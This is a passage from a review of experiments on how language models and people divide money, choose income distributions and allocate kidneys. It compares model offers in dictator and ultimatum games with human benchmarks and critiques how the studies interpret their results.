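The offers can still show whether the weight on being ahead is above or below ½, depending on whether they become more or less common as they approach half. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that most of these models prefer an equal split to keeping more when they play for themselves. It doesn't show that they dislike inequality five or ten times as much as people do. Taken literally, a weight of 3.7 would mean that OLMo 2 would rather both players got nothing than keep $100 and leave the other player with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out weights of 1 or more on being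 ahead for this reason. The dictator game couldn't test for such a preference because it gave the models no chance to destroy money.

A single pair of weights also does not describe a model in every role. Mistral Small 3.1's weight of 1.5 implies an equal split, but the model, as an adviser, proposed giving away about 1%.

### Personas, disguises and small changes in wording

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the offers by giving the models 60 detailed personas from a synthetic dataset based on the US population, such as a married secretary from Dallas. They collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between personas accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and at most 6% for any other model. Gemma 3 usually gave something when it had a persona, but it gave less if the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject.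 The other models mostly kept to near-equal splits but changed the reasons they gave. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, answering as an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and described this as a balance that suited her professional values.

Disguising the game had a stronger effect. In one version, a currency trader held a position worth $100,000 and could offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer refused, the trader would sell at the full market price. The payoffs match those of the dictator game, and again p = 0 earns the trader the most. Offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount.

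The researchers also changed the models' offers by altering their internal calculations. They measured the difference in a model's internal state between a prompt describing it as "a rationally optimizing agent" and one describing it as "a fair and equitable agent". Adding or subtracting that difference while the model answered made its offers more selfish or more equal. The researchers derived the adjustment from the currency version, but it also worked in the ordinary dictator game, and an extreme setting pushed even Gemma 3 towards equal offers.

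Einwiller and colleagues found a similar mixture of equal splits and sensitivity to wording in eight other models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request, ran each ten times, and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message). The models typically chose an equal split. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 rarely departed from it as the amount, unit and wording changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied much more, and gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

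Whether a prompt says "BTC" or "Bitcoin" should not affect what counts as fair, so Gemini's answer to one wording is weak evidence of how it would share money in general. Equal splitting is a more robust result because it appeared across models from different companies, different prompts and two separate studies.

### Recalling the literature

Economists have written thousands of pages about dictator and ultimatum games, and the models' training data probably includes many of them. A model might offer half because it recognizes the experiment and reproduces how people behave in it. Cook and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't try to separate recall from preference.

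Some of the models' written reasons suggest that they were drawing on results from the wrong game. Phi 4's written reason for offering 40% was that offers "around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 would have kept the whole pot if its offer had been rejected. If it shared to avoid rejection, its fitted weights reflect that mistake as well as any dislike of inequality. The average offer in dictator games is 28%, so a model that copied it would have offered less than Phi 4 did.

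In the currency version, the models' reasoning referred less to the literature, and they stopped sharing. This does not settle the question, because presenting the game as a currency trade also removed the reason to share. Few people would think that a trader owes an institutional buyer a discount, so people might also offer nothing, though nobody gave them this version. A better test would keep the social situation but change its familiar form, for example by describing a windfall for two neighbours that happens to arrive in one neighbour's bank account.

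Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the reasons the models gave that copying the literature plays little or no role in their ultimatum experiments. Those reasons are weak evidence, since a model can use what it has read without mentioning it. The offers are better evidence. If all the models had copied the human results, they would all have offered between 40% and 50%, but they did not.

### Offers that the other side can refuse

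Araujo and Uhlig gave the ultimatum game to six models, with pots from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. Separately, they asked the models for the lowest share a responder should accept. The table gives the averages as percentages of the pot.

| Model | Offer | Lowest acceptable share |
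|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 36 |

Llama 3.3's average offer, which looks the most human, combines two very different kinds of answer. The model typically offered around 90% when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended about 20% when it advised a person in the same situation. Scout and Mistral Small also gave away much less in the dictator game when the money belonged to a client.

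The size of the pot also mattered, although Cook and colleagues had found that it had almost no effect on dictators. Four models offered smaller shares of larger pots. In Araujo and Uhlig's regression, the DeepSeek model's offer to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. GPT-5 mini offered nearly the same share regardless of the pot's size, and Gemma 3 advised people to give away a larger share as the pot grew.

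Offers above half are hard to explain as a preference for equality. They leave the proposer with less than the responder, and a responder who dislikes inequality has no reason to demand more than half. Araujo and Uhlig call this behaviour the "altruistic mode" and suggest that it comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but they didn't test that. The models' explanations are mostly about getting the offer accepted. Mistral 7B advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of receiving any payment. That sounds more like a poor estimate of what the other side would accept than like altruism, since an offer of $5 would have been nearly as safe.

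GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake. Its offers are closest to the textbook solution, which assumes that the responder accepts anything, but real responders reject some low offers. Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer would lose if people rejected every offer below 25%. When GPT-5 mini advised one person on what to offer another, the loss would be about 92%. The 25% cut-off is a simplification, because some people would accept less. Still, a proposer who wants to earn money has to take people's dislike of unfair offers into account, even if the proposer doesn't share it.

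In the pirate experiments, where refusing a share had no stated penalty, Gemma 3 accepted shares of around a quarter of the treasure only 4% of the time when it could see just its own bundle. In the ultimatum game, where refusal leaves both sides with nothing, it would accept 12% of the pot, less than a quarter of an equal share. The tasks differ in other ways, but Gemma 3's strictness about shares evidently doesn't mean it would reject a deal when refusing would leave it with nothing. Mistral 7B might reject one, since it demanded nearly half of the pot on average.

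### One-off choices and repeated games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether models that split money equally in the dictator game also look after the other player's interests in other games that affect both players. They used Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

Their method tries to separate what a model values from mistakes in pursuing it. The first part is a utility function that combines the model's own money X, its partner's money Y, the gap between them and an environmental outcome E:

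U ∝ θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

If θₐ is 0, the model gives weight only to its own money, and if θₐ is ½, it gives equal weight to both players' money. The second part allows for imperfect decisions. A model may look only one round ahead, give less weight to later rounds, repeat its last action or sometimes choose at random. Abels and colleagues estimated both parts together so that they wouldn't automatically treat a short-sighted choice as selfish.

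They first gave the models 15 kinds of one-off choice, many of them established tests in which people divide money between themselves and someone else. All three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's money. The models then played three games, each lasting one to five rounds, with a partner who followed a known rule. In one game, each token a player contributed returned less than one token to that player but more than one token to the pair. The estimated weight on the partner's money was close to zero in all three games.

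Even in the last round, when there was no future to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted, so limited planning doesn't explain the difference. They may have treated the games as contests to win and the one-off questions as being about values. An equal split in a simple money question is a poor guide to how these models act when sharing competes with earning.

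Abels and colleagues also found that the weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings, which seems to contradict Cook and colleagues. The models were different, but the design of the tasks may also explain the discrepancy. When a pot has a fixed size, a player who values both people's money equally has no reason to prefer one split to another. Even a tiny dislike of inequality, or a habit of choosing the obvious answer, is enough to produce an equal split. The Fehr–Schmidt formula has no separate term for the other player's money, so fitting it to equal splits produces an estimate of a strong dislike of being ahead. Many of the choices in the later study changed the total as well as the gap, which makes it easier to distinguish a concern for the total from a dislike of inequality. A concern for the total would also fit how models often divided goods in the experiments by Hosseini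 and Khanna and by Cookson and colleagues.

Clear instructions changed the models' priorities. The average estimate of θₐ in the games was 0.93 when a persona told the models to care only about the partner's money, and 0.05 when it told them to care only about their own. Cook and colleagues' personas had much less effect on most models, perhaps because they described a person's job and background and left the model to guess how that person would share.

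### Paying to punish an unfair split

In a third game, an observer watches a dictator divide money and can give up some of their own to punish the dictator. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving personas to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The dictator divided 30 points, and the observer had 10. The observer could reduce the dictator's earnings to nothing for a price of 0 to 9 points.

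All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models responded mainly to whether the split was equal, punishing far more at 16–14 than at 15–15 but hardly any more at 20–10. They also responded less to the price than people did, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

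The sharp jump at 16–14 resembles the strict cut-off that GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied to their own shares of the pirates' treasure. The weak response to price is harder to interpret because the models had no use for the points. Participants also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before deciding, and a second experiment showed that this rating made both people and models more likely to punish. The effect was larger for three of the four models than for people, so it probably explains part of the gap in the main experiment.

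Wu and colleagues interpret the ratings as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a strongly negative number tends to choose an action consistent with that number. The experiment shows that the rating changes the decision, which both interpretations predict.

### What people expect of a model that acts for them

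The human averages describe what people do with their own money, but people may want a model that decides for them to split it differently. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, to rate every way of splitting £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game. Half rated a human dictator, and half rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. They used a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate (−1) to very socially appropriate (1). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings show what people believe others approve of, which is how the researchers define a social norm.

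People rated an equal split as the most appropriate for both kinds of dictator. But they rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when a model made it. The largest difference was 0.21, for a gift of £4. The difference for an equal split was 0.20, almost a third of the distance between neighbouring points on the rating scale. The main tests found no reliable difference for gifts of £8 or more.

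A model can't avoid this penalty by choosing what a considerate person would choose, because people rated even the equal split lower. They may object to delegating the decision at all, perhaps because it looks like an attempt to avoid blame. That explanation would fit the smaller penalty for splits that favour the recipient, but the experiment didn't collect people's reasons.

People were more accepting of models that refuse unfair offers. In a second experiment, 1,505 people representative of the US population rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between rejections by a person and rejections by a model acting for a person. They considered it more appropriate to reject offers of more than half when a model made them than when a person did, but this did not hold for low offers.

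Models could be judged against these norms or against what people do on average, but the two standards conflict. The typical dictator gives 28%, yet people consider half the most appropriate amount. A model that copied the typical dictator would therefore break the norm, but always giving half would often mean giving away more than the client would have. Scout and the Mistral Small models recommended that Player A keep nearly everything. Such splits served the client's financial interest, but the British participants rated them as inappropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou asked what society would approve of, but not how people would want a model to split their own money.

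## Choosing an income distribution for a group or a society

Taxing and transferring income can reduce the total, whereas splitting a fixed pot equally, as in the dictator game, does not. In some experiments, people or language models therefore choose among whole income distributions, where the more equal ones often have a lower average.

Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, gave models four such societies, each with a high-income and a low-income group. The table shows yearly incomes in thousands of dollars. The averages assume the two groups are the same size.

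| Society | High income | Low income | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 42.5 | 15 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Maximin selects D, where the poorer group earns 40. Maximizing average income selects A, although its poorer group earns only 10. A compromise is to guarantee a minimum income, or floor, and then choose the highest average among the societies that meet it. A floor of 10 excludes nothing and selects A, a floor of 20 selects B, a floor of 35 selects C, and a floor of 40 selects D. The compromise can therefore make the same choice as either of the other rules, depending on the floor.

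Equality also selects D, so choosing D doesn't show whether someone cares about the gap or about the poorer group.

### Caution behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls defended maximin with a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it, so they can't favour themselves. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar idea to argue that people would choose the highest average utility.

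But anyone behind the veil also faces a gamble, and may choose an equal society only to avoid a bad result for themselves. Suppose a person has an even chance of landing in either group and cares only about their own income x. Economists often describe such a person's caution with the formula

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1. A larger γ means a stronger dislike of risk. The next table shows the guaranteed income that this person would value as much as a random place in each society. For example, B is worth √(60 × 30) = 42.4 when γ = 1.

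| γ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 42.5 | 40 | A |
| 1 | 31.6 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 40 | B |
| 2 | 18.2 | 40 | 41.2 | 40 | C |
| 5 | 11.9 | 35.1 | 39.4 | 40 | D |

A cautious enough person chooses perfect equality even if they don't care about anybody else. People who are more averse to risk also tend to be more averse to inequality, according to studies cited in *Biases in choices about fairness*.

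One remedy is to measure attitudes to risk separately. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, compared the prices at which participants would buy and sell lottery tickets with the tickets' expected value. This measure correlated with support for only one rule, and only weakly (0.167). People who were more willing to take risks liked maximin slightly more, the opposite of what we would expect if caution led people to favour it. If lottery prices measure caution well, it explains little of what the 145 participants preferred.

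### Groups that guaranteed a floor

The same experiment turned Rawls's thought experiment into a group decision. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the procedure and combines the results with those of later versions. Five students read about four rules for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. After passing a test on the rules, each student made four practice choices, drew an income class from a bag and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income.

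The group then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted the chosen rule and assigned the students to income classes at random. Otherwise, they picked a distribution at random.

All 76 groups that had to agree unanimously and had no time limit reached agreement. Of the 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland that chose a rule, about three-quarters chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor. Ten chose to maximize average income with no conditions, and only one chose maximin, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. In the discussions, students wanted to keep people from going hungry but worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work.

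The floors were low in North America, averaging between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three sites. A floor of $11,000 would have excluded none of the distributions in the sample problem that introduced the task, because the lowest income in each was at least $12,000. The rule would therefore have selected the distribution with the highest average. Among Dong and colleagues' societies, the same floor would exclude only Society A. The North American groups apparently wanted protection against severe poverty, a much weaker goal than making the poorest person as well off as possible. Polish groups set a higher floor, averaging $19,733.

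The result counts against Rawls's prediction more clearly than against Harsanyi's. Frohlich and Oppenheimer used average income to represent Harsanyi's view, but Harsanyi was concerned with average utility. If an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, a society with a lower average income can have the highest average utility. With γ = 1, for example, B has the highest average utility.

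The rules people are offered probably also affect which one they choose. In five DeepMind studies described in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), people behind a veil were more likely than a control group to choose a rule favouring the worst-off over one that maximized the overall result. Fairness still played a significant part after the researchers accounted for attitudes to risk. But these participants were comparing two opposing rules, and the compromise that was popular in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment lies between them.

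### When a smaller gap costs other people money

With concrete payoffs, researchers can test how people trade off the total, the payoff of the worst-off person and the gap between people. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, asked economics students in Berlin to choose among three ways of paying three people. They later put the students into groups of three, assigned roles at random and paid each group according to the choice of the student who became person 2.

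In the games below, person 2 gets the same amount under every option, so self-interest doesn't favour any of them. The payoffs are in German marks, with person 2 in the middle, and 30 students played each game.

| Person 2's position | Largest total | Intermediate | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle; a smaller gap hurts both others | (16, 8, 5): 70% | (13, 8, 3): 27% | (10, 8, 1): 3% |
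| Poorest | (14, 4, 5): 60% | (11, 4, 6): 7% | (8, 4, 7): 33% |
| Richest | (11, 12, 2): 27% | (8, 12, 3): 20% | (5, 12, 4): 53% |
| In the middle; a smaller gap helps the poorest | (21, 9, 3): 40% | (17, 9, 4): 23% | (13, 9, 5): 37% |

In the first game, nine of the 30 students narrowed the gap by making both of the others poorer, but only one of them chose the option with the smallest gap. The game had no perfectly equal option. Instance 6 from Bonn did, and about a third of the students there accepted lower payoffs for everyone to reach equality. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that inequality aversion may matter more when an exactly equal option is available.

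When person 2 is poorest, the lowest payoff is 4 in every option, so maximin gives no reason to choose one over another. Eighteen students chose the option with the largest total, and 10 chose the one with the smallest gap. Some of those 10 may have disliked getting less than the others more than they disliked inequality in general.

When person 2 was richest, most students chose (5, 12, 4), the option that gives the poorest person the most. Engelmann and Strobel count this choice against inequality aversion because they measure each gap from person 2's payoff, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula does. By that measure, (11, 12, 2) is more equal, with gaps of 1 and 10 instead of 7 and 8. But the gap between the richest and poorest is smaller at (5, 12, 4), so someone who dislikes that gap would make the same choice as someone who cares about the poorest person.

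Engelmann and Strobel then fitted a statistical model to the choices from most of their games. Both the lowest payoff and the total helped explain the students' choices, while the Fehr–Schmidt terms added nothing significant. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, object that some of the explanatory variables can be calculated exactly from the others, so Engelmann and Strobel had to leave one out. Their choice of which variable to omit affected which motives appeared to matter.

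They also had other participants play the game in which person 2 is poorest. In Munich, 58% of economics and business students chose the largest total and 28% the smallest gap. Among students of other subjects, 25% chose the largest total and 54% the smallest gap. The contrast was similar in Zurich, where the comparison group included bank employees without a college education. Women were roughly 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the smallest gap, but political views made almost no difference. Inequality aversion therefore appeared weak in Berlin partly because the participants there were economics students.

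### Earnings from luck or merit

None of these payoffs came with an explanation of why one person had more than another. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) focused their experiment on the reason for the inequality. They paired online workers and assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. For some pairs a lottery decided who got the money, and for others the more productive worker got it. In a third version, a lottery decided, but redistributing the money took $2 from the winner for every $1 the other worker gained.

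Nationally representative samples of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians then acted as spectators. Each decided whether to redistribute the earnings of one pair of workers, who received what the spectator chose.

Let y be the share of the final total that goes to the worker who started with nothing. Almås and colleagues measure the remaining inequality by |1 − 2y|, which is 0 for an equal split and 1 if one worker gets everything. They describe a spectator's choice with the formula

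V = −(β/2)(y − m)² − c · y

Here m is the share that the spectator considers fair, c is the cost of redistribution and β is the weight on fairness. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = m − c/β. A spectator therefore chooses the fair share when redistribution is free and gives less when it has a cost. The reduction is smaller for spectators who put more weight on fairness.

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of the fair share. Egalitarians set m at ½ whatever the source of the earnings, while libertarians set it at 0, leaving the original earnings unchanged. Meritocrats set it at ½ after a lottery but lower when one worker was more productive. Each spectator saw only one version, so the researchers estimated how common each view was by comparing groups that saw different versions. For example, they estimated the share of libertarians from the spectators who left a lottery winner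 with everything.

On average, Americans chose an inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. With $6 to divide between two workers, those figures would mean splits of about $4.30 to $1.70 and $3.70 to $2.30. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats (37.5% in the United States and 42.5% in Norway), but the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. Spectators in both countries accepted much more inequality when it reflected productivity, and the cost of redistribution had almost no effect on their choices.

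Not every group shares that indifference to cost. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave a very similar task to 271 MBA students at Cornell University. The table compares the average inequality each group chose. The last column shows how much inequality increased after a lottery when redistribution was costly.

| Group | After luck | After merit | Increase due to cost |
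|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Richest 5% of Americans | 0.27 | 0.52 | not tested |
| MBA students | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Business undergraduates | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The first two figures for the US population combine four representative samples, while the effect of cost comes only from Almås and colleagues' sample. The samples also differ considerably. After a lottery, the MBA students chose significantly more inequality than two of the samples, but not significantly more than the other two.

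Individuals also differed in ways the averages don't show. Across the US samples, when luck decided earnings, the mean inequality participants left was about 0.30, but the median was 0.05. The typical American split lucky earnings almost equally, and a minority who left the winner with much more raised the mean. Among the MBA students, 44% fitted none of the three standard views. Many of these students took less from the more productive worker than from the lucky one, but still left the lucky worker with a larger share than the unlucky one.

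### Four models behind the veil

Dong and colleagues gave three surveys to four open models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3) and had no human respondents for comparison. They presented the results as a poster at a 2025 workshop, so the evidence is preliminary.

In the first survey, each model chose among societies A to D before being told which income group it would join. All four models avoided A. Phi-4 consistently chose D, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3 favoured B or C.

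The second survey added social mobility, the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income group. Each society had versions with low, moderate and high mobility, making 12 options. The table totals each model's 100 answers by society.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 6 | 32 | 46 | 16 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 14 | 26 | 44 |

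Dong and colleagues conclude that Phi-4 tends towards equality, while Gemma 3 favours utilitarian or risk-tolerant outcomes. Phi-4's answers fit a preference for equality, but they fit maximin and extreme caution just as well. The description of Gemma 3 is less convincing, because the model chose A in only 6% of answers, even though A has the highest average income and high mobility makes it more attractive still. Gemma 3's preference for B and C could reflect a guaranteed floor, moderate caution, or a utilitarian view in which extra income matters less to the rich.

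Gemma 3 kept the whole pot in the dictator game that Cook and colleagues gave it, and its avoidance of A could also be selfish. A dictator's income is safe, but behind the veil Gemma 3 could have ended up with $10,000, so a cautious, selfish player would make both choices.

Some of the models' answers don't fit any coherent preference. Everyone in D earns the same, so mobility in D makes no difference to anyone's income. Yet the models chose D 190 times, never with low mobility, and Phi-4 chose high mobility every time. Qwen3 chose moderate mobility in 78 of its 100 answers, although high mobility would give a poor person a better chance of earning more. The models may have chosen "high" and "moderate" because the words sounded attractive, without working out how mobility would affect incomes.

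In the third survey, the model was given a starting position and chose whether to move to another society. As a high earner in A, it chose to leave in 92 of 100 answers, although nobody in the other societies earns more than $60,000. It moved to C, where the highest income is $50,000, in 61 answers. But as a high earner in C, it stayed in only 22 of 90 answers and moved to B in 53.

Dong and colleagues attribute the moves from C to B to status quo effects, but a preference for the status quo would have kept the model in C. The question may have suggested that moving was the expected answer.

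The closest human comparison is with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups of students. Only one of the 81 groups chose maximin, whereas Phi-4 always chose the society that maximin selects. But the students were choosing a general rule after a long discussion, and they didn't know which distributions it would apply to. If they had seen these four societies, some might have found D attractive, since its average income is only $5,000 below B's.

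### Which people to compare a model with

A researcher adding a human benchmark would have to decide whose answers to use. If a model split earnings that came from luck so that inequality was 0.43, it would match the Cornell MBA students but leave much more inequality than the richest 5% of Americans did. The average Norwegian would also have redistributed more than the model.

Views vary more widely across the world. *Fairness Across the World*, an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, found that people disagree mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view is most common in Western countries. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press notice about the study. A model that took money from lottery winners would therefore match common opinion in Norway but contradict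 it in India. The average view across all 60 countries might not match common opinion in any of them.

Broad descriptions of social groups don't solve the problem either. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic. But the MBA students, most of whom were heading for well-paid management jobs, were less often meritocrats than the general US population.

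Field of study is a similarly unreliable predictor of people's choices. Business and economics students in Munich and Zurich and at Cornell gave more weight to the total than other people did, but economics students in Bonn chose equal divisions of goods more often than law students. A group that favours a larger total in one task may favour equality in another, so the human benchmark should come from the same task as the model's answers.

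Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, found that egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats in the United States and five European countries differed greatly in their support for taxes and transfers. A model that consistently applied one of these views when advising on tax policy would favour one side of a political disagreement, even if its answers matched a national average.

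People may also judge the same redistribution differently depending on who decides it. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), Chugunova and Luhan found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for redistributing earnings, but participants rated people's decisions as fairer. The British participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's experiment likewise rated most splits of £10 as less appropriate when a language model made them. People might therefore rate a model's decisions lower even if it redistributed income exactly as people do.

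## Choosing who receives a kidney

Unlike income, a kidney can't be divided between two patients, and the formal fairness criteria don't settle which of them should get it. Whoever decides has to consider facts about the patients, including need (how badly off a patient would be without the kidney) and desert (whether a patient's own conduct strengthens or weakens their claim). A coin toss would give both patients an equal chance of getting the kidney, which is the only thing they can share equally.

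In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, using human answers from earlier surveys. They presented the study in June 2026 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

### The patients and the prompts

For one of those surveys, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020) first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependants. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total.

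Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, described patients by age, drinks per day and number of child dependants. In a small survey, 60 people had to choose one patient from each of 15 pairs, while 62 others could flip a coin instead. A larger survey had 132 people in each group, and each person judged 40 random pairs.

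Dickerson and colleagues gave models the 28 pairs of profiles and 14 of McElfresh and colleagues' 15 pairs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers later added Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model went through the 14 pairs 60 times and the 28 pairs 30 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

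According to the prompt, the operation almost always succeeds and a patient who stays on dialysis will probably die within a year, so the patients need the kidney about equally. Age mainly affects how many years a patient would gain, past drinking may affect whether people think a patient deserves the kidney, and having children means that other people depend on the patient. But someone might also favour the lighter drinker because they expect the new kidney to last longer, so the attributes don't fully separate these reasons.

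### Inferring weights from paired choices

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a positive score pᵢ and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In their example, 100 people choose between each pair of three patients, a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set a's score to 1. The best fit then gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40, which predicts counts of 64, 71 and 59. The match isn't exact because only two scores can be adjusted to fit three counts.

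In the real survey, a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness has a score of 1. Changing the age to 70 lowers the score to 0.070, changing the drinking to five a day lowers it to 0.103, and adding skin cancer lowers it to 0.236. If the drawbacks act independently, their effects multiply, so the logarithm of a patient's score is a sum of weights:

ln p = w(old) + w(heavy drinker) + w(cancer)

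The sum includes only the drawbacks that the patient has. The scores above give weights of −2.7 for age, −2.3 for drinking and −1.4 for cancer. Treating the drawbacks as independent is only an approximation. It predicts a score of 0.024 for a young heavy drinker with cancer, but the fitted score is 0.036, so the two drawbacks together counted for somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects.

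The scores also indicate how divided people were. The model predicts that 60% of people, or 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070), would choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker if both were otherwise healthy. A language model that always chose the old light drinker would still agree with about 40% of people.

### Age, drinking and dependants

A profile's win rate is the percentage of its comparisons that it won. The table shows how much each attribute changed the win rate. For example, the figure for age is the average win rate of the four young profiles minus that of the four old ones.

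| | Age | Drinking | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 32 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 30 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44 | 40 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 41 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 45 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 52 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 | 49 | 22 |

Dickerson and colleagues report that people put age ahead of drinking and that nearly all the models did the reverse. The reversal is clear in Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and weaker in Claude. But Gemma and the other two Gemini models gave age and drinking nearly equal weight, and the DeepSeek models put even more weight on age than people did.

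A respondent who always compared age first, then drinking, then health would score 57 for age, 29 for drinking and 14 for health. The DeepSeek models came close to this rule, and Llama came close to a similar one that starts with drinking. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a university news article, Hosseini contrasts this fixation on one factor with the way people balance several. But the averages don't show that individuals balance factors. If half of the respondents always put age first and the other half always put drinking first, the average would be 43, 43 and 14. To test the claim, a researcher would have to look at each person's 28 answers separately.

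Models disagreed most about dependants. When patients differed only in their number of dependants, most people and most models chose the one with more, but Claude usually chose the one with fewer. Choosing between two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with a single dependant and one with two, Claude gave the kidney to the patient with two in only 8% of runs. The models disagreed further when attributes conflicted. Between a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma always chose the 18-year-old, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in 97% of runs.

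These preferences were also the least stable. When the prompt described patient B first, Claude's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 pairs. Almost all such changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants.

In the published temperature tests, GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker of two patients at temperature 1 but always chose the heavier drinker at 0 and 2. Most of the other models also reversed their choice on this pair. It is unlikely that raising and lowering the temperature would both have this effect, so the order of the patients' descriptions may have differed between runs.

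People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers to the 14 pairs. The models chose the patient they picked less often in 0.2% (Llama) to 6.3% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of their answers.

### Flipping a coin

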